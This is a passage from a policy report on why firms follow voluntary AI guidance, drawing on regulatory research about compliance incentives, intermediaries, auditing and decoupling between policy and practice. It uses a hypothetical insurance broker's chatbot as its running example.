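| Next-day review | 7 hours, plus about two phone calls | None | All 146 reach customers, and staff correct about 117 |
| Approval before sending | 7 hours, in short interruptions | Night-time questions wait until morning | About 117 never reach customers, and 29 do |

The off switch works best against a sudden, repeated fault, such as an update that makes the chatbot get every flood question wrong. It does little about scattered errors, which may never trigger an alert. It is also weakest at night, when nobody is in the office to use it.

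Next-day review catches scattered errors, but only after the customer has read the answer. That is usually soon enough, because few customers have a flood on the same day they ask about flooding. It is too late for someone who renews the wrong policy at midnight on a Friday and whose home floods by Sunday.

Approving answers before they are sent takes the same staff time as reviewing them the next day, but it delays the replies. The delay matters a lot to this broker because the manager bought the chatbot to answer people at night. If a question about cover has to wait until morning, the chatbot saves the staff little more than typing.

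Approval may also prevent fewer errors than the table suggests. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a long-standing trade-off in work with automated systems between trusting the machine too much and doing everything by hand. An employee who has approved 200 correct answers in a row may read the next one less closely, and the share of errors caught would then fall below four in five. The same paper cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A tired clerk with an "approve" button has the first but may lack most of the others.

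A stricter reading of "control" would rule out the chatbot. One interviewee in *Trust and Transparency in AI* said that proper oversight is possible only when people understand the input, the output and the steps in between. The broker's staff can see the question and the answer but not the steps, which happen inside a model that their vendor rents from someone else.

The manager's job would probably influence which policy she chose. She answers for the night service, so she has good reason to prefer the off switch or the next-day review, while the colleague who handles complaints might insist on approval. Whichever they choose, someone has to be responsible for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applied its planning template for human oversight to a hiring system and found a risk that responsibility would blur between two people, both formally appointed as overseers. At the broker, the manager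 could assume that the vendor watches the alerts while the vendor assumes that she does. The longer version of the National AI Centre's guidance tells firms to document who is accountable for human oversight and intervention across the supply chain. The short version, which a firm of 40 people is more likely to open, has only a general instruction, among its later steps, to make clear who is responsible for each part.

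## Why follow guidance that nobody enforces?

The insurance broker's manager can read the six practices in an afternoon, but following them takes staff time every week, and no official will fine the firm if it stops. Firms that follow such advice mostly do so because it is useful to them or because someone they depend on expects them to.

### Learning

Some firms want guidance. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) cites David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, who said that small makers of phone apps wanted to obey the law but knew little about it. Vladeck thought outreach would help them more than lawsuits, because firms so scattered and uninformed would not learn from a case against another firm.

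Workplace safety shows the limits of this motive. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) publishes advice for employers, but Baruch Fellner, a lawyer who represents them, said that very few had the expertise to use its details. Large companies with that expertise often knew more than OSHA and found the advice frustrating. The firms with the most to learn were therefore the least able to use the advice. Employers' interest also depends on the subject. Another lawyer in the field said they care when somebody could die, and contrasted this with paperwork exercises. Wrong answers about flood cover are between the two in seriousness.

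### Dependence on a regulator

Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, studied why American firms so often treat federal agencies' guidance as compulsory. Such guidance explains how an agency interprets a statute or plans to use its discretion, and by law it is supposed to leave room for other approaches.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, commissioned the research. Parrillo interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, usually for 60 to 90 minutes. Of the interviewees, 48% worked in industry, 26% in the agencies, 19% in campaign groups and unions, and 7% elsewhere. He started with the Conference's contacts, asked each interviewee for more names and let the conversations range freely. The interviews covered eight areas of regulation, and about half the interviewees were experts on either the Environmental Protection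 Agency (EPA) or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Firms were under the most pressure to follow guidance when they needed a regulator's permission. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and may spend $100 million on studies before it applies. One former senior FDA official's two rules for applicants were to find out what the agency wants and then "do it and don't argue".

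The power to delay approval gets companies to follow guidance almost as well as the power to refuse it. Carmakers need an emissions certificate before they can ship a new model, and waiting a year or two lets a competitor get ahead, so they do what the EPA's certification office asks. Pulp and paper mills need EPA permits too, but a mill's old permit stays valid while the agency considers its application for a new one. A former senior EPA official said that mills push back in a way that carmakers won't.

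Pesticide makers will run whatever studies the EPA's guidance suggests while they need the agency to register a product. Most registrations are permanent, though, and an EPA official said that once a maker has one, it can answer further requests with "thanks, we're not interested".

Banks follow guidance to keep their examiners' trust. A typical bank is examined for several weeks about once a year, and the rules are so complicated that it is bound to break a few. If it has followed the guidance, its mistakes look honest. A former Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something "was only guidance". One bank put up with criticism based on an article the examiner had written for the Federal Reserve's magazine, because it did not want a fight. A former consultant to the industry thought a bank would give up $10 million or $20 million of business to avoid antagonising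 its regulator, but might not give up $100 million.

Several interviewees thought such fears were exaggerated. One former federal official said that FDA staff who review a new drug don't know whether its maker is in an enforcement dispute with the agency. Firms that expect retaliation will follow the guidance whether or not they are right to expect it.

### Professional norms

The staff who deal with guidance often have a professional interest in following it. Drug companies have regulatory affairs departments, whose members usually trained in science or engineering. Coleen Klasmeier, a former FDA lawyer, said these staff treat guidance as "the law" and see disagreement with the agency as a failure, whereas lawyers are taught that argument is a normal way to reach decisions.

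Compliance officers probably also lean towards following guidance. Large companies hired many of them after 1991, when federal sentencing guidelines began to encourage compliance programmes. However, Parrillo found little public data on how much these officers influence a firm's response to guidance.

Most deployers have no equivalent specialist for AI. Even in workplace safety, a much older field, a former deputy head of OSHA said that full-time specialists are rare in companies with fewer than 500 to 1,000 staff. This would fit the Australian governance scores, where the share of high scorers rises sharply only among organisations with more than a thousand staff.

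### Firms that felt free to ignore guidance

OSHA approves nothing in advance, and it has so few inspectors that it could visit each employer only about once a century. Its fines are often between $3,000 and $5,000. John Newquist, who worked there for 29 years, said that the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". Fortune 100 companies did follow it, according to a consultant who advised them. A separate safety agency inspects each mine four times a year. Mine operators know their inspectors personally and accept guidance as routine.

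Lenders divided in a similar way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees large banks and more than 15,000 companies without a bank charter, such as payday lenders and debt collectors. Banks generally read its guidance and act on it. The other companies need no federal permission to merge or expand, and many never see an examiner. A former senior official said that they often hope the agency will never find them. The CFPB can examine mortgage servicers, which collect home-loan payments, while the FTC mostly has to sue them. A former CFPB official said servicers followed the CFPB's guidance more than the FTC's.

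Parrillo relied on the accounts of well-informed people, not measurements of compliance, and found those people by referral, which favours those who deal with agencies for a living. Two union-side safety experts said of OSHA that nobody knew how many employers complied. But the main pattern does not rest on industry complaints alone. Public Citizen, a campaign group that monitors the FDA, agreed with drug companies that the agency has the most leverage before it approves a product.

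Most deployers of AI are more like the small builder than the bank. The National AI Centre does not license or inspect anyone, or enforce a statute that its guidance could interpret. On Parrillo's account, a retailer with a chatbot has little outside reason to follow the six practices, though a bank might have some because its existing supervisors can ask about AI.

### AI in British finance

Britain has no general AI statute, but its financial firms already answer to the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England, which published a joint survey on AI in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied, and 94% of the 105 that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only about half of the 105 reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported leakage testing and periodic reviews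 of systems.

Very few of the 100 British businesses that DSIT's researchers met in 2025 had any rules on responsible AI. Supervision may explain part of the difference between these businesses and the financial firms, but so may differences in who responded. As Whittaker (2026), a lawyer at Burges Salmon, points out, the financial survey was voluntary, and a firm with no AI policy has little reason to tell its regulator. The financial firms were also probably larger, and they answered a year later.

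The gap between 94% and about half is harder to explain this way, because the same 105 firms answered both questions. A policy is quick to write and is the obvious document for a supervisor to request. Monitoring needs staff and software for every system, so some firms may not have finished building it.

The same firms were cautious about autonomy. While 80% had deployed AI agents, only 2% had agents with broad freedom to act, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as executing trades or approving customer outcomes. Firms might have been this careful even without a supervisor, since a bad trade costs them money directly.

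Supervisors can also give advice some legal weight without making a rule. The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published on 5 October 2026, presents examples of good practice and areas for improvement, some of them from its supervisory work. A firm is free to take a different approach, but it may have to explain why at its next meeting with the FCA. This indirect legal effect reaches only the firms that the FCA supervises.

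### A voluntary scheme that works like a licence

A US scheme for AI developers, not deployers, shows how much pressure companies can face to follow a voluntary arrangement when the government has other powers it could use. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a framework under which the government can review the most advanced models for up to 30 days. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes the order's clause that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

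The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order forced both models off the public market. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export-control law. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration.

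*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only and describes it as a de facto licensing system. It also notes that the government had still not published the framework in October. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what a developer risks by declining. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose access to its market, and it behaved much like the drug companies Parrillo describes. Deployers are involved only as customers, who may have to wait for a model or lose one they already use.

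### Reputation and contracts

A study that Parrillo cites found that of 54 publicly traded firms convicted between 2001 and 2010, the vast majority survived, and that conviction did not cause the few failures. Many American officials had concluded that prosecution would destroy any large company because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its indictment in 2002. But Andersen was unusually exposed because its business depended on being trusted.

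Insurance brokers also depend on customers' trust, so a story about a family left without flood cover could do a broker real damage. But few customers would learn whether the broker had followed the National AI Centre's advice. Concern for its reputation gives a broker a reason to avoid public failures and to display any badge that customers recognise, but no particular reason to follow the less visible parts of the guidance.

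Customers can set stricter requirements in their contracts, and public buyers can do this on a large scale. Hospitals and doctors search hard for the latest guidance on Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people. A former division director at the agency that runs it said they do this first because they want to be paid, and only then because false claims carry heavy penalties. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers on some contracts to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which shows that they have basic computer security. The scheme is otherwise voluntary. Investors and insurers can set similar conditions.

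Contract terms work best on suppliers that need the customer. In the British financial survey, third parties supplied 39% of the reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, and 34% of respondents cited limited transparency in external systems as a constraint on using them. A bank can insist that a small chatbot vendor hand over its test results, but it has much less leverage over the three largest cloud and computing providers, which accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships.

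The broker is too small to dictate terms to the developer behind its chatbot, and most of its customers are households, which will not ask for an AI policy. A local council that buys insurance through the broker might ask for one. But the council would probably request documents rather than check the chatbot's answers, because checking them takes expertise and time that a purchasing officer doesn't have.

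### Expected law and protection in court

Firms sometimes follow guidance because they expect it to become law. Makers of antibiotics for farm animals stopped claiming that their products promoted growth after the FDA issued guidance. An official at a public interest organisation told Parrillo that the makers partly expected a binding rule to follow. The makers also had other products before the FDA and wanted to stay on good terms with it. The threat of binding law had a similar influence on older industrial codes. Australian deployers of AI had this reason to follow guidance in 2024, when the government was drafting mandatory guardrails, but mostly lost it the following year.

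A statute can also give guidance weight by referring to it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required deployers to take reasonable care when they used AI for important decisions about consumers. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), they could show that care by running a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework. The framework stayed voluntary, but a deployer that ignored it would have needed another way to prove reasonable care.

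This credit never became available because the governor signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the old duties were due to start. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists what the legislature removed, including the duty of care, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences, which would have let a firm escape liability by proving certain facts. The new law instead requires transparency, documentation and rights for consumers when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* adds that the state's attorney general has until the same day to issue rules defining "materially influence".

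A firm that built a NIST programme only because of Colorado's law has lost the legal benefit it paid for. The programme may still help with customers or prevent mistakes, but firms that waited did better legally. Other firms may therefore wait the next time a government announces that its voluntary guidance will soon be binding.

Texas gives a narrower form of credit for following guidance. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, as enacted in 2025, protects a defendant that finds its own violation through an internal review, if it also substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The Act mostly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as deploying AI to discriminate unlawfully. An ordinary deployer that makes an honest mistake is unlikely to break it, so the protection gives such a firm little reason to adopt a framework.

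Guidance can matter in court even when no statute mentions it. American healthcare providers that follow an agency's mistaken advice have no automatic defence, but a good-faith attempt to comply may show that they lacked the intent needed for an offence. In a water pollution case, a lawyer at an environmental group thought a judge would treat guidance as persuasive at most. Examples involving AI guidance are hard to find. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a chatbot case, the tribunal applied ordinary principles of negligent misrepresentation.

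In a similar claim, the broker could cite the six practices as a measure of reasonable care, but it would then have to show what it had done to follow them. A policy alone might weaken its case. If the policy promises a weekly review of transcripts and nobody has carried one out, the customer's lawyer can quote that promise against the broker.

### When paperwork pays

Supervisors, customers and courts mostly see documents, so a firm can gain from measures that are visible to outsiders, such as a policy or a register. If it can buy these separately from controls that reduce harm, a firm that considers only its own gain adopts each when the gain exceeds the cost. When only the visible measures meet that test, the firm produces the paperwork without the controls.

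Br includes only gains to the firm. If a control prevents a loss that a customer alone would have borne, Br excludes that saving.

The broker's control is a next-day review of transcripts, which takes 365 hours a year and corrects about 117 wrong answers. All the figures here are invented. If one in a hundred of the wrong answers would have led to an uninsured loss averaging A$40,000, the review prevents A$46,800 of losses a year. Suppose customers would have recovered a quarter of that from the broker.

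| | Assumption | A$ a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bv | A 40% chance that having no AI policy loses a council contract worth A$30,000 in profit | 12,000 |
| Cv | 40 hours at A$60 for a policy, register and staff briefing, plus A$1,600 for an adviser | 4,000 |
| Br | A quarter of the A$46,800 in prevented losses | 11,700 |
| Cr | 365 hours of review at A$60 | 21,900 |

The broker writes a policy because it brings in A$8,000 more than it costs. It skips the review, which would cost it A$10,200 more than it would gain, even though the review would save customers and the broker together more than twice its cost.

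Under stronger liability, the review would pay for itself if customers recovered more than about 47% of their losses. At 50%, Br would be A$23,400. Keeping transcripts makes customers more likely to recover their losses, which gives the broker a reason not to keep them.

A stricter buyer might get less compliance. If the council asked for evidence of the review as well as the policy, meeting both demands would cost the broker A$25,900 and bring in A$23,700, so the broker would do neither and risk losing the contract. Doing both would pay only if the policy's expected value rose from A$12,000 to at least A$14,200.

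Real firms do not calculate this neatly. The manager can see a lost contract but not the flood claim that a corrected answer prevented, so she will probably underestimate Br. Staff also have their own standards, and the colleague who handles complaints may insist on the review whatever it costs. The two kinds of measure can overlap, since a named person accountable for the chatbot is visible to outsiders and may also fix its mistakes.

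The cheapest change may be to narrow the control itself. If questions about floods and storms were a third of the total but accounted for 80% of the losses, the broker could review only those. That would cost A$7,300 and save A$9,360, so the review would be worth doing even if no outsider ever asked about it.

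## What do trainers, consultants and other intermediaries do to the guidance?

The insurance broker's paperwork budget included A$1,600 for an adviser, who would probably read the National AI Centre's guidance more closely than anyone at the firm. The director and operations manager would then work from the adviser's version, perhaps a short briefing and a policy template. If that version leaves out testing, the broker may never test what its chatbot tells customers about floods.

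### Three parties instead of two

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party to earlier accounts of regulation, which treated it as a relationship between whoever makes a rule and whoever has to follow it. In its model, a regulator (R) works through an intermediary (I) to change the behaviour of a target (T), written R→I→T. The regulator can be a private body that issues voluntary standards. The intermediary is anyone who acts with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to influence the target, with or without a formal appointment.

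Regulators use intermediaries to supply what they lack, such as staff in the field, specialist knowledge, independence or the trust of the firms concerned. Intermediaries can also tell regulators which rules aren't working. Abbott and colleagues expect regulators to need more help with interpretation when a rule is broad or covers many sectors, and both are true of the six Australian practices.

Intermediaries also have their own interests. Inspection firms, for example, prefer checking documents to visiting sites because it is cheaper and easier to do consistently, so they lobby for rules they can check on paper. A firm that chooses its own auditor can shop around for a lenient one. *Enriching the RIT framework*, a follow-up article by the same three scholars, stresses how much depends on who selects the intermediary.

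The National AI Centre has almost no say in how intermediaries explain its guidance. It does not license them and cannot strike off the bad ones. The broker chooses and pays the adviser. *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* (Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019) discusses a similar weakness in global schemes for matters such as fishing and factory conditions, which cannot rely on state enforcement. It separates official intermediaries, which the rule-maker endorses, from unofficial ones, which may support a rule or gradually empty it of content. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 auditor is official, but most people who might explain the six practices to a small firm are unofficial.

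An unofficial adviser is accountable only to the client, so the advice is likely to keep the parts of the guidance that the client values. The broker's director wants to win the council contract and stay out of court. The advice also affects customers who get wrong answers about flood cover, but they aren't paying for it.

### Trainers, consultants and lawyers

Some of the British firms that DSIT's researchers interviewed in 2025 had hired an outside AI expert to train their staff. Others got advice from seminars and industry contacts. Interviewees also wanted government-backed courses, and awareness sessions through groups such as the Chamber of Commerce. The interviews were about AI adoption in general, so the training probably dealt more with using the tools than with governance.

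In Australia, Fifth Quadrant asked its 418 organisations about several kinds of outside help, and about training.

| Practice | Share that had done it |
|---|---|
| Took legal advice on possible liability | 34% |
| Consulted privacy and security experts on reliability and safety | 32% |
| Hired non-technical consultants or professionals to review systems for bias | 28% |
| Consulted experts on AI risk or responsible AI | 26% |
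| Required training for developers and deployers of AI products | 24% |

The organisations with the weakest governance were the least likely to have used expert help. Only 3% of those scoring below 25 out of 100 on governance had consulted an expert on AI risk, compared with 16% of those scoring 25 to 49. The overall figure was 26%, which implies that about half of those scoring 50 or more had done so. Consulting an expert raises the score by at most 3.3 points, so this explains little of the gap. Good advice may have raised the scores, or well-run organisations may be more willing to pay for advice.

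A trainer sells a session, which can include examples from the client's own trade and answers to questions that no document covers. The session tends to leave out whatever has to happen every week afterwards, because the trainer won't be there. A consultant sells documents and reassurance. For A$1,600, the broker might get a day of a consultant's time, which is enough to adapt a policy template but not to write and check test questions about the broker's own policies. A lawyer sells protection from liability, so they are likely to focus on the practices that matter in a dispute. All of them can win more work by making the legal risk sound larger or the remedy sound simpler than it is.

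### Insurers that give advice

The most detailed study of how commercial advisers handle vague rules concerns cyber insurance, which covers the costs of data breaches and computer attacks. US data security law is a patchwork of federal and state rules. Shauhin Talesh, a law professor, described insurers as "compliance managers" for businesses in the article *Data Breach, Privacy, and Cyber Insurance*. His later book, *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025), draws on 70 interviews with people in the industry, visits to eight conferences and a reading of 26 policies.

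Besides cover, insurers offered customers network scans, staff training, document templates, a few hours of consulting and rehearsals for a breach, but few customers used any of them. More than one corporate risk manager put take-up below 10%. Some customers feared that the insurer would use poor scan results against them when they made a claim. Others doubted the quality of the services, and premiums left little money to improve it. One security expert remarked that a provider could not supply $120,000 of security for a $20,000 premium. Insurers kept adding services because a long list helped to sell policies.

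Insurers could have made the precautions a condition of cover, but they feared losing customers to a less demanding rival. One company had answered "yes" to questions on its application form without knowing whether the answers were true. When it changed some of them to "no" at renewal, the insurer lowered the premium without asking any questions.

Insurers did check the forms when a customer made a claim, and they refused to pay if the answers were wrong. The broker's director might tick "yes" to following AI guidance on an insurer's questionnaire, hear no more about it for years, and then learn after a costly chatbot error that the firm has no cover.

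Insurers' customers did use the help offered after a breach, especially the lawyers. Insurers steered them towards approved law firms, which charged less in return for a steady flow of cases. Some of the lawyers interviewed said these firms often assigned junior staff, used standard letters and gave little advice on preventing the next breach.

Insurers, lawyers and security companies also decided in practice what vague legal terms meant. Many American laws require "reasonable" security without defining it. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, came to count as reasonable, although the main US health privacy law does not mandate it. In 2015 the health insurer Anthem disclosed the theft of personal data on about 79 million people, and law firms that work with cyber insurers began urging healthcare organisations to adopt the measure. A privacy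 lawyer told Talesh that about four years later regulators expected it too.

Adding multi-factor authentication was probably a good decision, since the US government's cybersecurity agency counts it among the most basic protections. But the people Talesh interviewed often judged what was reasonable by what other firms were doing, without careful evidence that it worked. An attorney described consultants who compared a client with the supposed industry norm, listed any major gaps and moved on. The same habit could make a weak AI measure, such as a policy that staff sign once a year, the accepted standard.

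Talesh concludes that insurers' preventive services are largely symbolic. The interviews support this for services that customers never used, but they cannot show whether insured firms suffered fewer breaches than similar uninsured firms. They also date from 2016 to 2022, and many interviewees described insurers competing hard for customers. Insurers facing less competition might demand more of their customers.

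### Auditors and who pays them

Certifiers provide an outside check on what a firm has done, which trainers and consultants usually don't. Accreditation bodies in turn check the certifiers. But a firm that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business. The system can fail badly. Abbott and colleagues cite a factory in Karachi that accredited auditors had certified shortly before a fatal fire in 2012.

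*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the client no longer controls the auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit and measure pollution in three seasons. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Taking the readings properly cost more, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

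A simple inequality describes the auditor's temptation. Let V be the value of keeping the client and p the probability that an honest bad report loses it. Let q be the probability that somebody catches a false report and L the auditor's loss if that happens. An auditor who cares only about money will falsify the report when

pV > qL

In Gujarat, auditors were likely to lose a client over an honest report because plants could go elsewhere, and unlikely to be caught over a false one because the regulator barely read the reports. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers and the state regulator made four changes for a randomly chosen half of the plants.

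| Change | Effect on the auditor |
|---|---|
| The experiment assigned each plant an auditor at random | The plant could not dismiss the auditor over a bad report, so p fell |
| A central fund paid a fixed fee that covered the work | Auditors had more to lose if the regulator struck them off, so L rose |
| Independent engineers repeated some readings, with a 20% chance of a check | False readings became easier to catch, so q rose |
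| From the second year, pay depended on accuracy | Errors cost the auditor money directly, so L rose again |

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The changes cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

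Pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports exposed these plants to the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. But they have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year.

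AI certification has the same conflict of interest, which would be harder to fix. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a fortnight later, but the adequacy of a company's AI risk assessment is a matter of judgement, and two honest auditors might disagree. Gujarat's plants also faced fines or closure, while no authority punishes a firm for failing a voluntary AI audit. More honest auditing might therefore reduce the number of certificates without changing the AI systems much. It would have more effect where a customer makes the certificate a condition of a contract.

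Certifiers could still use the repeat check. A second auditor could, for example, ask the broker's chatbot the same 50 questions about flood cover and compare the answers. This would test the chatbot as well as the paperwork, but ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers only the management system.

### Trade bodies and software vendors

A trade body can add sector detail, such as the twenty test questions for brokers' chatbots, and spread the cost across its members. Because those members fund the trade body, it has reason to leave out anything they would find expensive. But it also has reason to be stricter than some of them would like, because one firm's scandal can damage the whole trade.

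Most deployers deal with a software vendor, even if they never hire an adviser. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 71% of the businesses using AI to process or generate text had bought a ready-made product. A vendor can build a practice such as the "AI assistant" label into the product for every customer, but it can't put a senior person in charge of AI at the customer's firm or work out which of that firm's customers a wrong answer would hurt most.

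MYOB, which sells accounting software to small businesses in Australia and New Zealand, is one vendor that uses the guidance. In November 2025, its AI safety lead published *Unlocking AI's next leap forward* (Vido, 2025) on a news site for accountants. The article welcomes the cut from ten guardrails to six practices and points readers to the National AI Centre's short version and templates. Accountants advise many small firms, so this is useful publicity.

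Vido also writes that MYOB's latest AI products are "aligned" with the longer version of the guidance. Much of that document is about an organisation's own practices, so a customer who buys an aligned product still has most of the work to do. The article warns that many of the most powerful models come from overseas and escape local data protection rules. That overstates the problem, because Australia's Privacy Act binds many foreign companies that do business in the country. The warning also benefits local suppliers such as MYOB.

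Only 21% of the organisations Fifth Quadrant surveyed had assessed a vendor's performance claims before using an outside model, the lowest figure for any of the 45 practices. Even among those scoring 70 or more, half had not done so.

### A checklist beside the official text

SafeAI-Aus, a website for Australian businesses, has published two summaries of the government's 2024 standard. The site's *AI Readiness Checklist* has 20 boxes to tick and, according to the introduction, reflects the standard's ten guardrails.

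| Official guardrail, in short | What the checklist has | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability, strategy and training | Senior owner, AI policy, approval process, trained staff, a "vision" linked to business goals | Kept, with more detail |
| 2. Finding and reducing risks | Risk and impact assessments, controls on high-risk uses, recorded sign-offs | Kept |
| 3. Data governance, privacy and cybersecurity | Data inventory, Privacy Act compliance, anonymised data, protection of the firm's intellectual property | Intellectual property added; security named only in supplier contracts |
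| 4. Testing and monitoring | Both | Kept |
| 5. Human control, with the ability to intervene | Human oversight of important decisions | Narrowed |
| 6. Telling people about AI | Nothing | Dropped |
| 7. A way to challenge outcomes | Nothing, though there is a process for reporting incidents | Dropped |
| 8. Openness along the supply chain | Checks on vendors and their contracts | Now runs one way |
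| 9. Records that a third party can assess | Records of models, prompts and key decisions | Kept, without the third party |
| 10. Engaging the people affected | Nothing | Dropped |

The checklist omits three guardrails that mainly protect people outside the firm, and adds items that mainly serve the firm. It does ask for an assessment of effects on people's rights. But the broker could tick all 20 boxes while using a chatbot that never identifies itself as AI and gives customers no way to dispute an answer.

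The scoring is also faulty. A score of 21 to 30 counts as "Advanced", but there are only 20 boxes, so a firm that ticks them all is still "Mid stage" and ready only for pilots. One box covers whether vendors align with the guardrails. A manager could tick it based on a vendor's own statement, and a customer or insurer might then rely on the manager's score.

The other summary, SafeAI-Aus' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard (10 Guardrails)*, uses its own ten headings. It splits testing and monitoring into two headings, adds "Support human autonomy" and has no heading for challenging outcomes or engaging the people affected. It also dates the standard to November 2023, ten months too early.

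In other ways the checklist is easier to use than the standard. For each guardrail it sets a minimum, a better and a best level. Under transparency, the minimum is a "Powered by AI" label, which the broker could add in an afternoon. The checklist tells readers to use it alongside the standard, and anyone who does so will find most of what it leaves out, but a busy manager might well read only the checklist.

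The omissions are more likely to reflect the checklist's intended reader than a sales tactic, since no adviser obviously profits from unlabelled chatbots. The checklist is written for a business asking whether it is ready for AI, and such a business thinks first of its own risks. The omissions weren't needed for brevity either, since the National AI Centre's own short version still covers telling people about AI and letting them challenge outcomes.

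In a hypothetical example, 50 out of 1,000 small firms would follow the full official text if no checklist existed. When a checklist appears, 300 firms follow it, including 20 of those 50.

| Practice | Firms doing it without the checklist | Firms doing it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch (in both texts) | 50 | 330 |
| A way to challenge outcomes (official text only) | 50 | 30 |

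Even an imperfect checklist would do a lot of good here, because 280 more firms would test their systems and only the 20 that switched would do less than before. The loss would be larger if customers, insurers and regulators came to treat the checklist as the standard, as happened with multi-factor authentication, because firms would then have little reason to do anything it omits.

The National AI Centre could compare popular summaries with its own text and publish the differences, though it cannot stop anyone from publishing a poor summary. Fixing this checklist would require three more boxes and a corrected scoring scale.

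## Do deployers change their practice or only their paperwork?

When its adviser leaves, the insurance broker has an AI policy, a register of systems and a director accountable for them. Whether customers get better answers about flood cover depends on what staff do day to day. Sociologists have studied the gap between formal policy and daily work since the 1970s.

### Why organisations adopt structures they barely use

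In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations that do very different work have similar departments, plans and job titles because they gain from looking properly run. Funders, regulators and customers trust an organisation that has these expected parts, whether or not they improve its work. The parts often suit the daily work badly, so organisations let their formal structure and their practice diverge, without anyone necessarily lying. Managers avoid inspecting too closely, trust their staff to do a sensible job and report whatever is easy to count. A hospital, for example, can count the patients it treats more easily than those it cures.

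Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied the idea to legal rules. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which drew on a survey of 346 organisations, Edelman argued that employers responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. These showed attention to the law while leaving managers much of their old freedom.

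In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues analysed 1,024 federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly took the existence of compliance structures as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether those structures worked. Under two Supreme Court decisions from 1998, for instance, an employer can defeat some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. Employers usually prove reasonable care by pointing to a policy with a complaints process. Edelman called this pattern legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help to decide what the law requires.

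"Maintain human control" is at least as vague as "do not discriminate", so Edelman's theory predicts that deployers will respond to it with policies and committees. In the theory's later step, a court or regulator accepts these as evidence of compliance, but voluntary guidance has no court or regulator to do so. A statute can fill that gap, as Texas's does by protecting some firms that follow a recognised framework.

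Visible structures can change practice, though. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested several in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), using three decades of workforce data from 708 American workplaces. Diversity training did least to increase the share of women and Black men in management. Giving responsibility to a committee or a dedicated post brought the broadest gains. An AI committee might also change practice if it has the power to stop a project.

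Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two problems in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a rule that its staff do not follow. In means–ends decoupling, the staff follow the rule but it does little to achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to spread, because outside monitoring makes it harder for an organisation to ignore its own rules but does not improve them. The broker would have a policy–practice problem if nobody read the chatbot's transcripts, and a means–ends problem if someone read 20 a week, chosen at random, and almost never came across a question about floods.

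### A gap of 35 points, or 21

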